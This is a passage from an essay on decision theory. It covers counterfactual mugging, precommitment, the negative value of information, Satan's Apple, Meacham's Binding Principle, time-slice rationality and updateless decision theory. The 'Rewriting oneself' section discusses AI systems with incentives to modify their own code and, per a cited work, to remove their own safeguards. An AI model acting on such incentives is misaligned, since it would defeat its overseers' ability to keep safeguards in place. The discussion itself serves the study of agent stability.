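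If the driver judges honest promises equally well, an unbound agent expects to lose $990,000 and a bound one $10,990, so binding is worth $979,010. It is worth the same in the transparent-box problem, because adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues note that followers of either theory would take a binding precommitment to leave the small box behind in that problem.

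The hitchhiker who pays is alive and in the city because they are someone who pays, while the mugged agent who pays on tails gets nothing in return. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging calls the hitchhiker's problem "all-upside" and the mugging "mixed-upside", because in the mugging the benefit goes to another possible self.

### How long each theory will still commit

How much an agent will pay to bind itself depends on when it gets the offer. The maximum fees below follow from the values for CDT and EDT in abramdemski and JoshuaFox's scanning example.

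| Time of the offer | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega's scan | Up to $4,950 to bind itself | Up to $4,950 to bind itself |
| After the scan, coin not yet revealed | Up to $50 to stay unbound | Up to $4,950 to bind itself |
| After hearing "tails" | Up to $100 to stay unbound | Up to $100 to stay unbound |

After the scan, the CDT agent's decision to bind itself to pay can no longer influence the prediction and can only cause a 50% chance of losing $100. The agent therefore changes its mind before it learns anything about the coin, so conditioning is not the only source of its reversal. The EDT agent's reversal comes from conditioning alone.

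A CDT agent may not know whether the scan has happened yet. Let r be its probability that the scan is still to come. Binding gains $4,950 if so and loses $50 on average if not, so it is worth

4,950r − 50(1 − r) = 5,000r − 50 dollars,

which is positive whenever r is above 1%. An agent that thinks it might someday meet an Omega thus has reason to bind itself early, well before it is confident that a scan is coming. But once it is nearly sure that the scan is in the past, it will turn down binding even for free.

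### Paying not to know

The EDT agent can also avoid the loss by giving its answer before it learns the result. If Omega offers to take the answer early, the agent will say that it would pay, and it expects $4,950, compared with $0 if it waits to hear how the coin landed. It would therefore pay up to $4,950 to answer first. Covering its ears during the announcement would not be enough, because it could infer from the request for $100 that the coin landed tails.

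Information normally works the other way. The farmer who had to decide when to harvest earned $638 on average by listening to the forecast. Without a forecast, the chance of rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, so waiting is worth $534 and harvesting at once is worth $500. The farmer would wait, and the forecast is worth $638 − $534 = $104. In general, when the payoff and probability conditions hold,

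Σ P(o) × maxₐ u(o, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(o) × u(o, a).

The left side is the value of choosing an act after seeing the observation o, and the right side is the value of choosing one act without seeing it. The left side is at least as large as the right, because an agent that has seen o can still choose the act it would have chosen without seeing it.

The mugged agent can also hear "tails" and pay anyway. But it won't if it chooses by posterior expected utility, and Omega bases the heads payment on a prediction of whether the agent would pay after tails. The news is harmful because Omega has anticipated how the agent will use it.

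The loss in the transparent-box problem has the same cause. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an EDT agent that would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full. Blindfolded, the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes only the large box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, it takes both boxes and expects $11,000, so the blindfold is worth $979,000 to it. *Functional Decision Theory* treats this as alarming because an agent that expects information to be useless or misleading could simply ignore it.

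A blindfold doesn't help a CDT agent, because it takes both boxes whether or not it can see inside them. Answering Omega early doesn't help either if the scan is already over. The agent can protect itself only by binding its choice before the scan.

Avoiding information is less strange when other people are involved. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* contrasts a lone Bayesian decision maker, who should never refuse to wait for free information, with the players of a game, who may assign it a negative value. A player who learns something may act differently, and opponents who know this may respond. Liu finds that relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can restore the usual result. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Omega also responds to how the agent would use what it learns,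 although Omega is not a player with interests of its own.

The agent may even have a reason to avoid thinking. The wiki entry describes a variant that replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi. If an agent would refuse to pay once it knew the parity was unfavorable, then before playing it should prefer not to work out the digit.

### Rewriting oneself

People bind themselves with contracts and promises, which they can break. A computer program that can edit its own code can bind itself more thoroughly, so much of the discussion of the incentive to do so concerns artificial agents. As abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out, a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself, and they regard such modification as inherently risky.

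Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a capable CDT agent that foresaw the loss would only partly repair its own way of deciding, despite its incentive to fix the problem. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent will play against an exact copy of itself, in four steps.

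1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, the CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, then at step 3 it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent leaves its code alone and defects. Its preferences are the same at both steps, but what its choice can cause has changed, just as in the mugging after Omega's scan.

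Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent rewriting itself at time t would adopt a rule that does well on problems of this kind that begin after t and badly on those that began earlier. Suppose such an agent rewrites itself on Monday and faces two counterfactual muggings on Wednesday, one by an Omega that scanned it on Sunday and one by an Omega that scanned it on Tuesday. Each Omega has tossed a fair coin that landed tails. The agent pays the Omega with the Tuesday scan and refuses the one with the Sunday scan, though the sums and odds are the same.

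Old scans of a program's code can cost the program a lot of money. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, an honest researcher who predicts programs reliably has a copy of a wealthy program's original code. The researcher also has a virus that, if released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program would pay. Before the researcher decides, the program gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

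If the program would take that chance, the researcher could tell from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent regards the researcher's copy as causally separate from itself, so it sees no way to influence the prediction. If it is certain that the virus is coming, the rewrite seems only to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might then pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. Whether an agent pays to bind itself or to keep the flaw can thus depend on when the prediction was made. Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

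These idealised agents know the whole situation and compute every expected value exactly, which no real program does. The arguments therefore show the direction of an incentive but little about its strength in practice. The direction still matters to people who want a system's properties to last. *Understanding Trust* starts from the worry that an AI system might have a motive to remove its own safeguards, and examines which properties of an agent persist over time. It studies expected-utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory, which select policies by their prior value.

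### A card game without Omega

Scott Garrabrant devised the card game between Alice and Bob to do without a coin-tossing Omega, so it offers a reply to the objection that all these losses depend on a being that can read minds. According to the wiki entry, he prefers the game because the mugging can feel like an attempt to trick you, whereas Alice's predicament comes from her own wish to keep a secret.

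Alice loses p² dollars when Bob assigns probability p to her card being high, whichever card she has. The rules give Bob a reason to be honest. He loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really believes with probability b that it is high, his expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p = b. So he reports what he believes, and Alice cannot talk him into anything else.

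We have seen that always hiding the card costs Alice 25 cents on average, while revealing it whenever it is low costs 50 cents. She might try a compromise and reveal a low card only some of the time. Suppose she reveals it with probability r and never reveals a high one. Bob, who understands how she plays, then assigns a hidden card probability 1/(2 − r) of being high. She hides her card with overall probability (2 − r)/2, so her average loss is

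(2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)² = 1/(2(2 − r)).

| Chance of revealing a low card | Bob's probability for "high" when she hides | Average loss | What revealing a low card saves her at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $0.33 | $0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Every increase in r raises her average loss. It also makes revealing a low card more tempting when she has one, because Bob has become more suspicious of hidden cards. (The wiki entry's summary has this the wrong way round, with Alice doing better on average if she always shows a low card. The rules in *Embedded Agency* give the figures above.)

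The result doesn't depend on how Bob gets his information. Since his beliefs are accurate, his probability p for "high" averages 1/2 over the two cards, whatever Alice does. The average of p² is the square of that average plus the variance of p, so her expected loss is 0.25 plus the variance. If Bob learns nothing, the variance is zero. Any policy that tells him something about the card increases the variance, and telling him everything makes her expected loss 25 cents higher than telling him nothing.

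Before the deal, Alice would pay up to 25 cents to commit to hiding her card. *Embedded Agency* specifies that she would want to commit visibly, since Bob would still be suspicious of a hidden card if he didn't know about the commitment. She would pay just as much to have the card dealt face down and be unable to look at it, as long as Bob knows she hasn't looked. In either case, she is paying to keep her choice from depending on the card. Someone who declines to answer questions only when the answer is embarrassing has the same problem, because each refusal gives the secret away.

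Bob still has to predict Alice, but an ordinary person who knew her habits could do that roughly. The stakes are smaller than Omega's, but a CDT or EDT agent reveals its low cards and so loses twice as much on average as it would by always hiding them.

### A game in which refusers lose on both branches

A refuser has one remaining objection to these calculations. On tails, someone who refuses Omega is $100 better off than someone who pays, and the $4,950 is an average that includes money nobody received. That objection doesn't work in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which the wiki entry credits to Chris Leong and, independently, to a user called Cousin_it.

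Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on hearing the opposite result.

| Policy | Net result on heads | Net result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

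Paying only on tails has the same results as paying in the original mugging, so the new game amounts to two muggings, one in each direction. It is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent on heads and the agent on tails. On each branch, refusing leaves the agent $100 better off, whatever it would do on the other. An agent that therefore refuses on both branches ends up with $0 however the coin lands, while one that pays on both ends up with $9,900. Binding itself to pay on both branches would be worth $9,900 to the agent, and with any smaller fee it would come out ahead whichever way the coin landed.

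The $10,000 in this game arrives on the actual branch, which gives some agents an ordinary reason to pay. This makes the example weaker evidence than it seems against the rule that an agent should ignore what it would have done on a branch it has ruled out. Suppose an agent has heard "tails" and is sure that it would act the same way on heads. If it pays, it can infer that it would have paid on heads, that Omega predicted this, and that $10,000 is on its way. The agent need not care about the heads branch, and the result of the toss is irrelevant to its reasoning.

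The agent does not have to be sure of the prediction to pay. Let s be its probability that Omega predicted payment on heads given that it pays on tails, and let t be the same probability given that it refuses. By EDT's formula, paying is worth 10,000s − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000t, so the agent pays whenever s exceeds t by more than one percentage point. Only an agent that sees almost no connection between its two choices, or a CDT agent that regards the prediction as settled, gets $0.

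A defender of the example can reply by making the branches less alike. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. An agent that decides consistently might pay the smaller sum and refuse the larger, so it can no longer infer one choice directly from the other. Paying on both branches would still leave it $9,900 ahead on heads and $9,800 ahead on tails, but to be sure of these gains it seems to need a policy covering both cases.

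The change weakens the inference but doesn't remove it. On tails, s now has to exceed t by two percentage points instead of one, still a small gap. Both payments are tiny next to $10,000, and most ways of deciding that lead an agent to pay $100 would also lead it to pay $200. The reply works fully only against an agent whose choices on the two branches are nearly independent.

An agent that considers each branch alone is certain to lose $9,900 or $9,800 in the symmetric game, a stronger result than the average loss of $4,950 in the original. But an agent that cares only about the actual branch can pay in the symmetric game because of the correlation and still refuse in the original, where Omega pays nothing on tails.

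## Whether the inconsistency is a fault in the agent

People who defend refusal accept that, judged before the toss, it is costly. They deny that the cost reveals anything wrong with the agent.

### Wanting to be someone who pays

Before the toss, almost everyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, and Yudkowsky's argument for paying starts from that wish. Because Omega asks for nothing on heads, the only way to be that sort of person is to hand over the $100 on tails, when doing so is a pure loss. Someone who refuses on tails shows that they lack this disposition, even if they still claim to want it.

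An agent that refuses to pay can admit that being a refuser would have cost it $10,000 on heads, but deny that this has any bearing on a decision made on tails. The coin has landed tails, the agent made no commitment, and no actual person would have received the $10,000. Repeating the point about heads therefore doesn't answer the refuser.

Payers often suggest that you should act as if you had committed yourself in advance. This works in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking only the opaque box finds $1,000,000 inside. On tails in the mugging, however, an agent does better by acting as if it had never committed itself. It keeps its $100, and its refusal shows that it was in fact uncommitted. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky urged readers to care about winning and to drop any rule of reasoning that gets in the way. An agent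 that refuses to pay on tails can claim to be following that advice.

The refuser's position feels stronger when the loss is greater. Suppose the coin lands tails and Omega wants to cut off your hand. Had it landed heads, Omega would have saved your life if you were someone who would allow this. You might well have agreed to these terms before the flip, but it is much less obvious that you must hold out your hand now because of an agreement you would have made but didn't.

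### Who receives the gain

Abram Demski distinguishes all-upside from mixed-upside cases by who benefits, and this affects how an agent can defend paying. The hitchhiker can point to the result, but the mugged agent can point only to an average, in which everything that favours paying comes from heads. Defending payment with the $4,950 figure therefore means assuming that heads should still count after the agent has heard "tails". Yudkowsky makes the same assumption, because the wish to be a payer comes from that average. But a refuser who dismisses the average because the coin landed tails is also assuming what is in dispute, that only the posterior matters, so neither calculation gives the other side a reason to change its mind.

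Some people may simply care about what would have happened to them on heads. For them, paying is an ordinary purchase, and no special theory of choice is needed to explain it. But it is hard to see why everyone should share this concern. An agent could surely be indifferent to people who don't exist, since we can imagine agents with much stranger preferences, such as enjoying being hit with a hammer. Caring about the other branch explains why some agents pay, but it doesn't show that agents who don't care about it are wrong to refuse.

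A related argument appeals to reciprocity. Suppose someone would risk great harm to save your life, trusting that you would do the same, and you can save theirs by sacrificing your hand. You might think the trade fair, even though nobody agreed to it, because your life could have been the one at stake. But this case differs from the mugging because the person you rescue exists and benefits. An agent that cares only about the actual branch can always reciprocate with real people in this way and still refuse to pay Omega.

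A more ambitious argument for the view that heads should count starts from what decision theory is for. Someone who studies the mugging is working out how to act if it ever happens. No coin has landed yet, and the student already knows everything about the deal that a player would know on tails, except that the coin landed tails. The student currently estimates that people who pay do better, and so has reason not to adopt a theory that recommends refusing. The student doesn't have to value an unreal branch to reach this conclusion, because both branches are still possible at that point.

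The mugged agent's reversal differs from an ordinary change of mind. If you set out for the grocery store and learn that it is closed, you go home. You had planned to go only if it was open, so the news changes what you do without changing what you think you should do if the store is closed. It would be odd to decide in advance to go even if the store is closed, then turn back on learning that it is. The mugged agent does something like this. It took the possibility of tails into account when it judged that paying would be best, and it reverses that judgement on hearing "tails".

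Judging each theory by its own standard at the moment of choice would not settle the matter, because the test is circular. An EDT agent that asks which acts have the best expected value once it knows its situation will always get the answer that EDT gives, and the same holds for any other rule. The argument from the purpose of decision theory avoids this circularity by using the agent's present estimate of how well each rule will do. The result is also stable, because an agent that adopts a paying rule will judge by that rule when Omega asks, and so will still favour paying.

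The refuser's best reply is that this covers only future muggings, and Nesov's agent had no chance to prepare for the one it faces. A payer can answer that upbringing, evolution or a designer shaped the agent's way of deciding before the coin landed. That identifies a better disposition for the agent to have been given, but it doesn't explain why an agent without that disposition should act as though it had it. The payer could make a weaker claim, that refusing a few muggings is a forgivable mistake for an agent still learning how to decide, but refusing them forever is a fault.

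There is also an argument for paying that leaves the dispute open. Let w be the agent's probability that heads should still count at its prior weight, and suppose that dollar values are comparable between the two standards. Paying is then worth

4,950w − 100(1 − w) = 5,050w − 100 dollars,

so the agent should pay if it gives the payers' view more than about a 2% chance of being right. This may be good advice for anyone who meets Omega, but it depends heavily on the stakes. If Omega asked for $5,000 instead of $100, w would have to exceed two thirds. It also gives no help in deciding what w should be.

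### Satan's Apple

Refusal can also be defended by blaming the inconsistency on the agent's circumstances. The best-known source for this defence is "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, *Mind*, 2004), which discusses agents that make a series of sensible choices and end up with a disastrous result.

In the puzzle Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. The philosopher Christopher Meacham assigns the first piece a value of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10.

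Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any other. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. Either way, she gains by taking the piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first ten would have given her about 0.999.

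The reasoning would fail if Eve had to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that she would then be choosing among collections of pieces, and many finite collections are far better than the complete apple. None of them is best, because she could always add another piece. If she could bind herself, she would be in the same position, since she could commit at the start to a million pieces and no more. Merely planning to stop at a million doesn't help, because she is free to reconsider when Satan offers the next piece, and taking it is still an improvement.

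Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, she is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others should do the same, and the result is terrible although nobody has given bad advice. An adviser who follows EDT might refuse his piece because his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers were refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reasoning.

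They also reject the idea that Eve's individual choices are rational but her sequence of choices is not. They argue that people only ever face one decision at a time, so a norm that applied only to sequences could not motivate anyone. On their view, Eve does badly in situations like this because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, observe that agents in such puzzles are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Philosophers usually treat this vulnerability as a sign of defective preferences, but these agents' preferences have no obvious defect.

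If the defence works for Eve, it should also work for someone who refuses Omega. Eve can foresee that she will end up with −9, whereas the refuser only misses out on $10,000 on heads and loses nothing on tails. But unlike the refuser, Eve learns nothing about the world between one piece and the next, so conditioning plays no part in her loss.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this defence into a general rule, which the defence's proponents told him they accept. According to the Binding Principle, if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. An agent can bind itself if it has extra options, each leading straight to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. Willpower doesn't count as binding, since a strong-willed agent that makes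 its plans by standard decision theory and carries them out will still get the outcome the theory leads to.

The principle protects EDT better than it protects CDT, although followers of CDT proposed this defence. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction precedes the agent's birth. Binding doesn't help a CDT agent there, because nothing it does can influence the prediction, so the principle can't excuse its loss. Similarly, in the mugging, the principle excuses an EDT agent's failure to collect on heads, but it doesn't excuse a CDT agent whose first chance to bind itself comes after Omega's scan, because that agent would turn the chance down.

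Defenders of EDT need the excuse for a betting example that Meacham takes from a later paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whether it hears "you will win" or "you will lose", because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. It expects to finish $7 behind. Before hearing anything, it would have committed to betting on the Yankees. Like the mugged agent, it does worse by its own earlier estimate because it conditions on true information, though here no one rewards it for its disposition.

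Meacham argues against the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city using a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. If the man leans towards one city, he comes to expect Death there, so CDT favours the other. Whichever city he picks, he will wish he had picked the other.

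Some defenders of CDT replied that the problem tends to disappear for agents that have mixed acts, meaning they can let a random device choose. If the man has a coin whose toss Death can't predict, he can use it to survive with probability 0.5. Meacham objects that this is a different problem. The original man has two options and almost no chance of surviving, while the man with the coin has infinitely many options and faces a less powerful Death. Mixed acts would help the man, as omniscience would, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Binding changes the problem in the same way, because telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in a different situation.

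The principle would also excuse a great deal. In Reed Richter's longer version of the puzzle, the man is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from either, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. A man who follows CDT sets off towards one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns round. He repeats this for four hours, until he has to hurry to whichever city is closer. He would have avoided walking back and forth if he had been able to bind himself, so according to the Binding Principle, his behaviour is no objection to CDT.

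Meacham suggests that the principle seems plausible because people confuse it with a weaker one, that it is unfair to hold a bad result against a particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. The weaker principle is an instance of the idea that people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. But some theories do avoid these results without binding, such as one that tells the agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The mugged agent can follow this advice, since it has the $100 and can still pay Omega.

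Another test is whether a decision theory recommends following itself. Meacham sets aside agents that expect to forget things, change their values or disobey the theory, because anyone might want to restrain a future self like that. Even without these complications, EDT fails the test when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. It also fails in the mugging, because before the toss the agent expects to do better by following a rule that requires paying.

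Meacham's objection defeats one defense of the agent, but it does not show that the agent is at fault. The Binding Principle concerns counterintuitive results, and people disagree about whether refusing Omega is one. Eve's expulsion is bad by preferences she holds throughout, whereas an agent who refuses Omega on tails is satisfied with the outcome. Meacham himself counts violations of the principle only as marks against a theory, and allows that standard decision theory may still be the best one overall.

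### Newcomb Insurance

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends inconsistency with a different argument. He argues that an agent controls only its present act, so it can rationally plan one thing and later choose another. He is replying to Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which uses a game called Newcomb Insurance to argue against CDT.

The transparent box is now empty. The opaque box contains $100 if an almost infallible predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. After you choose, but before you see what was in the opaque box, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75, and if you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25.

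| What you do | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a CDT agent is confident in the predictor and bets "accurate". Knowing this in advance, it can settle on taking one box, if it thinks the predictor expected that, or on taking both, and either way it ends up in one of the two "accurate" rows. But whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "accurate", and taking one and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "accurate". So the agent knows that another pair of choices would have left it better off.

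Ahmed finds this embarrassing for CDT because the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that you shouldn't choose an act when you know some alternative would leave you better off. He thinks whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where CDT violates it.

According to Schwarz, the principle for sequences fails because you never get to choose a row. If you are about to take one box, switching to both would not get you $175, because you would still bet "accurate" afterwards and finish with $25. By the time you bet, you have already chosen your boxes. You can't bring about the better pair at either point, because it differs from yours in both acts. Schwarz says you should treat your future acts like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but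 neither could have made that happen alone.

If you made both choices at the same moment, you would control both, and the table would describe your decision correctly. Schwarz grants that this dependence on timing is strange. You want the same things at both stages, and in between you learn nothing about the world except what you have chosen. Like the CDT agent after Omega's scan, you depart from your plan without learning anything relevant.

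It is less clear how far this helps an agent that refuses to pay. It explains why the agent, before the toss, can only hope that it will pay on tails, unless it can bind itself. But the better outcome in Newcomb Insurance was out of reach at every stage because it required two acts at different times. Paying Omega requires only one act, and on tails the agent has full control over it. By then the agent values paying differently, and a limit on its control can't justify that change.

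### Whether an agent must agree with its earlier self

One can also question whether an agent ought to be consistent over time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden maintains that when we assess rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person (that person at two different moments) isn't importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two different people. Lenman, reviewing Hedden's book in *Reasons without Humans*, identifies two central claims: that every requirement of rationality applies at a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

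*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a fundamentally diachronic requirement as one that you could violate over a period of time without violating any requirement at a particular moment. If there are no such requirements, an agent that favours paying on Monday and refuses on Tuesday resembles two people who have different evidence and disagree.

Hedden says that his view also conflicts with conditioning, understood as a rule about how new beliefs should fit old ones, so a refuser who relies on his view can't appeal to a duty to update its earlier beliefs. It has to argue instead that its present evidence supports tails, which is easy because Omega is honest and has just announced tails.

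In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni applies Hedden's idea to updateless reasoning, using the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If your earlier self can bind you to leave the $1,000 behind, it should do so, and then you don't need a special theory of updateless choice. If it only forms an intention to leave the money, you are no more obliged to follow that intention than other people are obliged to follow a social norm because you have endorsed it.

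One objection is that people would never get anything done if their intentions did not bind them a moment later. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary life, either nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, or the intention leaves nothing to decide. When you talk yourself into going to the gym, momentum and the hope of results make it easier to exercise once you are there, whereas seeing $1,000 in an open box makes it harder to leave the money behind.

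Others object that your later self shares your values and so must want you to be a millionaire. DiGiovanni agrees, but your later self can already see what the boxes contain, so leaving the $1,000 would not make the million any more likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a similar question about the hitchhiker: if you would rig a bomb to blow off your arm unless you paid the driver, why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with a harmless driver who demands that she burn $5. Few people would think she had to burn it. The comparison is persuasive only if you already regard your earlier self as another person. The driver picked you up because you were expected to pay, whereas your mother's willingness to burn money played no part in your rescue.

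DiGiovanni accepts that your earlier self may have good reason to convince itself that updateless reasoning is rational. That reason doesn't apply if you never had an earlier self that would have wanted to bind you. People may also mistake an intention for a commitment and make the sacrifice without having secured the benefit.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, take a position between Hedden's and the usual view. They start from an example by David Christensen. A man thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker bets the husband that it will rain, staking $1 against his $3, and bets the wife that it won't, staking $2 against her $2. The husband and wife each consider their own bet fair. But together they lose $1 whether it rains (he loses $3 and she wins $2) or stays dry (he wins $1 and she loses $2).

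Philosophers use the same kind of guaranteed loss to argue that one person's beliefs should fit together over time. Christensen objected that this argument would also require a husband and wife to agree about the weather, which he thought absurd, and he concluded that it fails for one person at different times too. Easwaran and Stern reply that whether a couple's disagreement is a fault depends on whether they want the same thing and can talk to each other. A couple buying dinner together have gone wrong if one shops for a picnic while the other buys a roast to eat by the fire. Two mathematicians on opposite sides of the Cold War may each have half of a proof but no way to communicate, and Easwaran and Stern call their failure tragic rather than irrational.

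On one view, people, or the time-slices of one person, are under pressure to cohere when they share a goal and can coordinate, and the pressure is weaker when they share less or can coordinate less. The arguments for this view concern degrees of belief, and the mugged agent's beliefs are not at fault, because it conditions exactly as Bayesians recommend. If we extend the test to its plans, the agent wants money both before the toss and after seeing tails. But before the toss it wants money on either branch, whereas an agent that refuses to pay after tails wants money only on the tails branch. Whether the earlier and later agents share a goal depends on whether heads should still matter, so the test can't settle the original dispute.

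The test distinguishes between muggings by how well the two selves can coordinate. If Omega explained the deal a week ago and the agent decided then to pay, the agent on tails remembers that decision and can act on it. Nesov's agent made no earlier decision about Omega, so on tails it can at most work out what its earlier self would have wanted.

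## Choosing a whole policy from the prior

An agent that has heard "tails" can still work out which policy it would have preferred before the toss. The most direct remedy for the reversal is a rule that makes it follow that policy. The agent ranks its policies by expected utility under the prior, picks the best, and performs the act that policy assigns to what it has observed.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a rule of this kind, now called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output, Y. For each possible Y, it works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X would then receive Y. The choice would also affect programs that never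 run S but are logically tied to it, such as a predictor that works out S's output without running it.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program. In his version Omega asks for the money on heads and pays out on tails, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". If it lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure on S and adds $10,000 if the procedure predicts that S would pay on "tails". With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays finishes with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses finishes with $100 either way. The difference is the familiar $4,950, and the algorithm never sets the probability of heads to zero.

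In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong user Cousin_it (2010) puts the same reasoning in plain language. The decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, so agreeing to pay wins more overall. Learning that you are in the tails universe doesn't change the weights.

### Three rules side by side

Let O be the agent's observation, o what it actually observes, and π(o) the act its policy assigns to o. The rules are as follows.

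EDT: perform the act a with the highest E[U | π(o) = a, O = o].

UDT 1.0: perform the act a with the highest E[U | π(o) = a].

UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E[U | π], then perform π(o).

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, drops the observation from EDT's formula, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox put it. The observation still determines which of the agent's answers is under consideration. An agent that hears "tails" asks what would follow from its answering "pay" to "tails", without discarding the possibilities in which it never hears "tails".

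As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the function that supplies the probabilities in UDT 1.0 takes three arguments: an input, an output and a possible history of the world. In UDT 1.1, it takes only a possible history and a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The search for the best mapping therefore doesn't use the actual input, so an agent could search once, remember the mapping and look up each act in it.

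Here is the mugging under each rule, with a perfect predictor.

| Rule | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What the agent does on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |
| UDT 1.0 | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| UDT 1.1 | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |

The two versions of UDT agree here because the agent has a choice only on tails, so its answer to "tails" is its whole policy.

### When an agent fails to match itself

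The versions give different results when the agent has a choice on both branches and the best choice on one depends on its choice on the other. In an example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets it choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

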